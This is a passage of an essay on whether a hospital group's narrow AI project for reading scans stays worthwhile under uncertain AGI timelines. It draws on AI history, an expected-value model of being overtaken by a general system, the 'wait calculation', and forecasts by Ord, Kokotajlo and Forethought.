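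### From dog breeds to language models

In his 2004 slides, McCarthy also called learning classifications "a very limited kind of learning problem". But in 2012, a neural network's win in the ImageNet image classification contest led much of the field to take up deep learning.

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled. Each entry had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, about 120 of them breeds of dog. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with many layers. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Most vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

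Telling a beagle from a basset hound has no obvious connection with general intelligence, so McCarthy was right that the problem was limited. But little of the method was specific to dogs. The three researchers had shown that a large network, trained on many examples with graphics chips, could beat systems that relied on features experts had designed by hand. Others soon applied the same method to speech and text. They also borrowed particular inventions from image recognition. In 2015 a team at Microsoft won the ImageNet contest with a much deeper network, in which shortcuts carried information past some of the layers. Large language models still use these shortcuts.

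McCarthy also wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for human-level AI, if people knew how to program them. The 2012 network took two graphics cards five or six days to train. Judging by peak speeds, the leading supercomputer of 1977 would have needed about 300 years to train it. A cleverer program might have needed far less time, as McCarthy believed, but nobody has found one.

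Research on machine translation produced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's general models. Around 2014, neural translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, encoded it as a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. This worked poorly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed the problem by letting the program look back at every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones, a method called attention. In 2017 eight researchers at Google removed the word-by-word reading and relied on attention alone. During training, their transformer could process all the words in a sentence at once, which suits graphics chips, so engineers could train much larger models on much more text. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Within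 a year OpenAI had built the first GPT by training a transformer on thousands of books to predict the next word.

Research on games contributed to the method used to train language models such as ChatGPT. DeepMind's early Atari program learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, so the same program could learn many games. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the score with human judgement. They showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. That same year, OpenAI published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI combined PPO with human comparisons to make its language models follow instructions, and then used much the same process to train ChatGPT.

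An example closer to the scan group's own work is U-Net, a network that Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox at the University of Freiburg designed in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images. For one of their tasks, they had only 30 images to train it on. U-Net shrinks an image to identify what it contains, then enlarges it again, using direct links between the two stages to restore fine detail. Developers later built U-Nets into Stable Diffusion and other programs that draw a picture of almost anything from a written description. Many newer image generators use transformers instead, but for several years this general technology relied on a network designed for medical imaging.

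These cases are strong evidence against the founders' complaint, especially Minsky's version of it. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* reports that he lamented that researchers had over-specialised in areas such as neural networks. That account is second-hand, but it fits his history. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert wrote *Perceptrons*, a book on the weaknesses of early neural networks. MIT Technology Review's *What Marvin Minsky Still Means for AI* (2016) notes that people have blamed the book for turning researchers away from neural networks for years.

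The more direct attempts at general intelligence have contributed less. Douglas Lenat's project Cyc began collecting common-sense facts by hand in 1984 and had a couple of million when Minsky spoke to Discover. Language models learned most of their common sense from text. They also passed university exams without first learning to reach or grasp, so the companies that built them skipped the early stages of the route Adams and colleagues had planned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because far more people and money went into narrow work. DeepMind and OpenAI also set out to build AGI, so people with the founders' goal took some of the most important steps, though they did it by working on Atari games and simulated robots.

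### Narrow work that left little behind

Expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, best support the founders' case. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and recommended treatment, and within its limits it did better than practising doctors. But McCarthy (1983) points out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or the passing of time. He calls such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then.

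MYCIN's developers took out the knowledge about bacteria, kept the software that applied the rules, and used it for other subjects, including lung disease. But experts had to supply a new set of rules each time. Nilsson (2010) traces a line of Stanford programs from MYCIN, through one that helped manage cancer treatment, to ATHENA, which advised doctors on high blood pressure at several American veterans' hospitals. So this narrow work helped patients for decades but contributed almost nothing to today's general models.

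Deep Blue contributed even less to general AI. IBM's engineers built special chips to examine about 200 million chess positions a second, and chess masters helped them decide how to score each position. Neither the chips nor the scoring was much use for anything else. Deep Blue's more general method, searching through possible moves, was decades old. McCarthy liked a colleague's comparison of chess in AI research to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it reveals how inheritance works. But he complained that people had started focusing on winning, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races.

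Research on a single subject can include both work that helps to build general AI and work that doesn't. Before 2014, the best translation programs used huge tables of matching phrases and separate components for word order. Engineers spent years refining these tables and components, which fell out of use along with the programs.

### Whether outsiders still contribute

In 2012 a professor and two students built the world's best image classifier with two graphics cards. Today a few companies train the leading general models, spend vastly more on each one, and publish much less about their methods. Outside groups can no longer test an idea at the scale of these models, and may never learn whether a company has used their idea.

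Some ideas from outside the large AI companies still get into general models. In 2021 Jianlin Su and his colleagues at a small company in Shenzhen proposed a new way to represent each word's position in a text for a transformer. They tested it on tasks including translation and matching similar Chinese legal cases. Google and Meta soon adopted the method for large language models, and many other developers followed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, whose adapted versions did so well in programming contests, combine transformer layers with Mamba, a design that two American academics published in 2023 after testing it on language, audio and DNA. Both methods are good evidence that outsiders can still improve general models. They are weaker evidence for narrow research, because their inventors were looking for general methods from the start.

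People outside AI companies now have a better chance of supplying material that general AI can learn from. The companies buy many of their automatically graded training tasks from other firms. A specialist who turns a difficult part of their job into such a task helps to build general AI, whether or not they want to. Mathematicians did this with Lean and its library, which most of them built for their own purposes. The scan group could do the same with old scans whose outcomes it knows, if the hospital and the law allowed it.

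A set of checked scans would mostly make a general model better at reading scans, whereas the transformer made models better at nearly everything.

### Chollet's opposite charge

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, worries that AI research is too concentrated on one kind of general system. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI's success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI, had drawn in nearly everyone who might have tried something else.

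Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles he had published in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. People find most of them easy, but language models had done badly for years. In December 2024, a test version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI. By August 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

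This change weakens his original charge. He sees o3 as different in kind from the language models he was criticising, because it searches for a solution to each new puzzle instead of relying on memory. But OpenAI built it by training a language model further, so the research he had called an off-ramp led to a system he thought important. He has also started a company to pursue a different approach, which gives him a stake in the argument.

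Chollet's general worry is still reasonable, since neural networks were themselves neglected for a long time. Nobody knows how far other approaches would have got with the same money, or whether investors would have provided it without ChatGPT. But even if Chollet is right, his argument supports variety more than narrow research. For example, a group that trains a standard network on a new set of scans is doing narrow research but isn't exploring a neglected idea.

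### What kind of narrow work carried over

In his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson listed 22 technical tools that AI research had produced and asked whether they would help to achieve human-level AI. Three of them are now central to training language models: neural networks, backpropagation (the standard way to adjust a network after an error) and reinforcement learning. All three are ways of learning that don't depend on the subject matter. Most of the other tools have little or no part in that training.

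A rough way to predict whether a narrow project will help general AI is to consider what would remain without the parts specific to its subject. Removing French and German from the 2017 translation system leaves a transformer that can learn from almost any data, while removing chess from Deep Blue leaves a fast computer running an old search method. OpenAI's hand-built strategy for o1-ioi was so specific to one contest that the next general model didn't need it.

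Narrow research is also more likely to help build general AI if existing methods can't solve the problem. In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous, because the brute-force methods that worked in chess didn't work in Go. DeepMind had to combine search with networks that learned to judge positions, and a later version also taught itself chess. If Deep Blue's methods had been enough for Go, AI researchers would have learned much less from the game.

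For every medical imaging project that contributed to general AI, as U-Net did, thousands contributed nothing. If one project in a thousand produces a general method, a funder who supports thousands can expect a few such methods, but a single group can't use that to justify three years of its own work. The scan group could better claim to be helping general AI if it were training a model to recognize a rare disease from 30 images, which existing methods do badly, than if it were adjusting a standard network to suit the hospital's scanners, though the adjustments might help more patients.

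## How an uncertain arrival date changes the value of a project

The main reason to build the scan model is to help patients, and how many it helps depends on how long hospitals use it before a general system makes it redundant. Nobody knows how long that will be, but the group can still calculate the average number of patients helped over the general system's possible arrival dates.

### A simple model

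Suppose a project takes *d* years to finish and then produces one unit of benefit a year for up to *L* years. For the scan group, one unit could be the value of a year of better readings. The benefit stops once a general system can do the same job, so the project produces nothing if that happens before the group finishes.

If there is a 70% chance that the general system hasn't arrived in a given year, that year adds 0.7 units on average. The project's expected value is therefore the sum of these probabilities over the years from *d* to *d* + *L*.

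The sum is easy to work out if the chance of arrival is the same every year. With a median wait of *m* years, the chance that the system hasn't arrived is a half after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m* years, and 2^(−t/m) after *t* years. Adding this up continuously gives:

expected value = (m / ln 2) × (2^(−d/m) − 2^(−(d+L)/m))

Suppose a project needs two years of work and could then be useful for ten. If the median wait is also two years, the first part of the formula is 2 / ln 2, or about 2 / 0.693 = 2.89, and the second is 0.5 − 0.016 = 0.484. Multiplying them gives 1.4 units, compared with 10 if no general system ever arrived.

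| Median wait for the general system | Expected value | With a three-year lag before hospitals use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 16 years | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| 24 years | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Even odds on 2 or 24 years | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| It never arrives | 10 | 10 |

These numbers are only an illustration. Counting from 2026, 16 years matches the AI Impacts date for HLMI, 24 years matches the date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and two years is close to the earliest forecasts from AI companies. These all forecast human-level AI, not a system that reads scans well enough.

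Moving the median arrival date from 24 years away to 16 reduces the project's value by less than one unit. The scan group can therefore ignore most of the disagreement between surveys about the 2040s and 2050s. Its decision depends mainly on how likely replacement is in the next few years.

Someone who can't choose between two forecasts should average the project's values under each, not the dates. If forecasts of 2 and 24 years are equally likely to be right, the project is equally likely to be worth 1.4 or 8.2, so its expected value is 4.8. Averaging the dates would give 13 years and a value of 7.0.

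The lag in the last column is the time hospitals need to test, approve and install the general system. The lag helps the scan project most when the general system comes early. Even a system that arrived today couldn't replace the scan model before year three, so a group that finishes in year two is sure of at least one year of use.

### Where a constant chance misleads

Few forecasters think the chance of arrival is the same every year. In his TED-AI forecast from early 2026, which *Broad Timelines* reproduces, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year, a median wait of about four years, and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. A constant yearly chance with the same four-year median would give a 16% chance of arrival within a year and a 1% chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

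The formula therefore undervalues a project whose benefits come late, because it gives almost no weight to a very long wait. The project in the table is worth 3.4 units if we assume a constant chance of arrival with a four-year median, and about 4 if we join Kokotajlo's probabilities with straight lines. He has since moved his forecast earlier, but the shape of the curve would still matter.

Assuming a constant chance also ignores what the group would, in practice, learn as time passes. If it began by thinking the two-year and 24-year forecasts equally likely, and the general system hadn't arrived after two years, the probability it gives the longer forecast should rise to about 65%. A project that looked doubtful at the start can therefore become more worthwhile halfway through.

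Replacement may also be gradual. A general system might match the scan model on common fractures years before it does so on rare ones. The scan model's yearly benefit would then shrink rather than stop.

### What the model leaves out

The table gives the project's value but not the value of the group's alternatives. A value of 1.4 units is a good reason to continue if the next-best project is worth 1.0. If both projects would take equally long and the same general system would replace both, an early arrival date reduces their values by the same proportion. The ranking changes only if the projects differ in how long they take, how long their results last, or how much of the work AI can do.

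The model also understates the harm of losing a year of benefit. A perfect system in 2031 won't help a patient whose fracture a doctor misses in 2029, so Bostrom's argument for leaving research to later minds is weak here.

Some of the group's work may stay useful after a general system arrives. Suppose its labelled images are worth 0.3 units a year after the system replaces its model, because hospitals use them to test or improve that system. With a two-year median, the project's value rises from 1.4 to about 4.0. With a 24-year median, it rises only from 8.2 to 8.7. A group that expects to be overtaken sooner should therefore give more weight to producing work that will stay useful afterwards.

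*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a similar point about research on keeping AI under control. Even a very incomplete research plan gives a later AI system something to continue, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument is more persuasive for an unusual idea than for a standard scan model, which a capable AI would think of anyway.

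Finally, governments or companies might slow AI down. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an immediate slowdown that delays every possible arrival date by five years. With a two-year median, the project's value nearly doubles, from 1.4 to 2.7 units.

### When it pays to wait

The group could also postpone the project until it has better tools. Working out whether this saves time is called the wait calculation, after a problem in space travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considered a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. A ship that left soon might take thousands of years, and a faster one that left centuries later could overtake it.

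Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes a ship that would need 12,000 years to reach its destination. If the speed people can reach doubles every century, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. But Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's best departure date as about 635 years from now, with a voyage of 145 years. A crew that left then would travel more slowly but arrive 780 years from now, ten years sooner.

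So there is a best time to leave, and waiting beyond it only delays the arrival. Kennedy's "incentive trap" is that people may never leave because they always expect somebody to overtake them. He considers it irrational to stay at home for that reason alone, since growth might slow, and then those who had left early would have done better.

The mathematics is simpler when researchers are waiting for faster computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every 18 months. If researchers wait *s* months and then buy a new computer, a calculation that would take *N* months on today's computer will finish *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months from now.

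At first, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about *N*/26 months. If *N* is less than 26, a month of waiting saves less than a month of computing, and the researchers should start now. If *N* is larger, they should wait until the calculation would take 26 months and then begin. For example, if they wait a year before starting a 41-month calculation, they will finish about three months sooner than if they had started immediately.

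AI companies face the same choice when they train large models. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would lose to runs that started later with better hardware and algorithms.

For the scan group, the answer depends on how fast AI speeds up its work. If AI doubled the group's speed every 18 months, the group would finish its three-year project soonest by waiting eight or nine months to start, but would save only about six weeks. If the speed doubled every six months, the group could wait a year and finish 21 months from now instead of 36. The second case assumes that a very fast trend continues. *Simulations* (2012) describes even Moore's law, the trend in computing power, as an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

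Both cases also assume that AI speeds up the whole project, but following up patients will take as long as ever. Delaying part of a project is often better than delaying all of it, so the group should start collecting scans now and leave the programming and training until the end, when the tools will be better.

Starships are also a misleading comparison in one respect. Kennedy (2013) notes that the travellers' technology stays the same after they leave. A reader commenting on One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* points out that an AI project can switch to each new model as it comes out and keep its data, its tests and what its staff have learned. A scan group that has collected good images can train next year's network on them in a few days.

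Ethan Mollick, who wrote that 2024 post, had spent years building games that teach business skills. One of them led teams through inventing new products. Then GPT-4 appeared, and he made a chatbot that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He says he could have waited, but that he could never have gotten AI to help him build a game if he hadn't spent years building them himself. He suggests that people who go ahead partly to learn should experiment more and worry less about the finished product.

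A commenter on Centauri Dreams had a similar experience with a calculation that ran for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But he learned a lot by writing the program, and he pointed out that waiting works only for people who aren't making the computers. If everyone had waited, nobody would have bought the slow machines that paid for the fast ones. The scan group can wait for general AI because others are building it, but it can't wait for someone else to label its rare-disease scans if nobody else has them.

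### Planning for early dates or for a broad range

Toby Ord thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a narrow range of dates. In March 2026, his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, by the loose threshold he prefers, was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

Ord applied this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After finishing *The Precipice*, he believed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best about half the time after they allow for AI. People's best option is often several times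 better than their second best, so it can lose a lot of value and still be the best.

His 80% depends on his own forecast. Someone using the same method who gave AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years would count only 40% of the book's value. That forecast is easier to defend since METR's November report.

Ord doesn't think uncertainty is an excuse to relax. He compares people who do relax to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists this among common planning errors, along with choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. The scan group could easily make the second mistake by giving weight to how foolish its members would feel if a general system overtook them a month before they finished, even though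 that feeling wouldn't harm patients.

The main argument for concentrating on early dates is that effort may achieve more if AI comes soon. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early arrival, and an hour of AI safety work does three times as much good in that case as it would otherwise. The early case then accounts for 0.9 of the 1.6 units of expected good, or 56%, even though it is less likely.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether effort counts for more if advanced AI arrives soon. It compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. A 2027 date raises the risk of AI taking over and leaves safety work more neglected, but a later date gives people time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem better.

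Preventing a takeover may also be worth more if human-level AI comes later, because governments would have longer to prepare for other dangers, such as a few people using AI to seize power. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% better if human-level AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

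Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, and should concentrate on early dates. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions well quickly. For work on making the future better in other ways, Forethought favours dates more than ten years away. It describes these conclusions as rough, and the estimates are mostly judgement, but the analysis does show that the answer depends on the person as well as the date.

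This debate concerns work on AI itself. A correct scan reading is worth the same to a patient whether human-level AI comes in 2028 or 2050, so an early date doesn't make the scan model more valuable. If effort on AI safety counts for more when time is short, an early date raises the value of the group's alternative.

### What can't be left to later AI

A group that expects powerful AI soon could keep the parts of its work that AI won't be able to do in time and leave the rest. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try to separate these two kinds of work. They discuss civilisation-wide problems, but much of their reasoning also applies to a research project.

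They accept that some work should wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until that happens, and the later results will far outweigh the early ones. They expect the biggest gains in subjects that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and a smaller speed-up where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments.

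They give several reasons to act early anyway:

- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. AI might be good enough to help someone seize power before it is good enough to help prevent that.
- An opportunity may close. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space went almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Some things take years however clever the adviser is, such as negotiating a treaty, building an institution or training people.
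- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

The second and third also apply to the scan group. It can record how well doctors read scans without AI only while some of them still do, and it can't speed up patient follow-up.

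MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early work can bring forward the date at which AI becomes useful for a particular problem. They suggest collecting high-quality data from the field, writing well-defined questions for AI, and removing rules that would block its use. A hospital that has sorted out patient consent and data security before a better system arrives might start using it a year before a hospital that hasn't. For a group that expects its model to be overtaken, such preparation could be the most valuable use of its remaining time. The group's model would also be replaced sooner, which is fine if the aim is to help patients.

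Narrower AI research is harder to justify when the work is purely intellectual. Finding a better way to arrange the layers of a neural network that reads medical scans requires no patients or regulators, and an AI system that had become good at AI research could probably do it in an afternoon.

### When to drop, shorten or keep a project

Dropping the project makes sense if a general system will probably do the job before or soon after the group finishes, hospitals could switch to it quickly, and little of the work would still be useful. Even then, each member needs something better to do, and another scan project of the same length would probably be overtaken too. If the team would be hard to put together again, the group should want stronger evidence before stopping.

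Shortening is often better than stopping. In the simple model, each extra year of building reduces the project's value by 29% if the median wait is two years, but by less than 3% if it is 24 years. Suppose the scan group could spend one year on a plainer model instead of three years on the full one. With a two-year median, the plainer model is the better choice if it provides more than half as much benefit a year. With a 24-year median, it has to provide more than 94% as much. With even odds on the two medians, the figure is about 86%, so the group should choose the quick version only if it is nearly as good. (All this leaves out the two years of work that the group would save, which is a further point in favour of the quick version.)

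The group can also keep its three-year plan but commit to only six months at a time. At the end of each period, it could test the best general system on scans the group has never published. If that system performed as well as the group's own model, the group could stop building the model and keep collecting images and outcomes. It would then have lost a few months of programming rather than three years.

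A project is worth keeping at full length if it helps people soon after it finishes, if its slow part produces something a general system would still need, or if it is unlikely to be replaced within a few years. The last condition can hold even if human-level AI is quite likely by 2040. With a 16-year median, the project in the table loses only about a quarter of its value, which is less than the error in most research groups' predictions of their own success.
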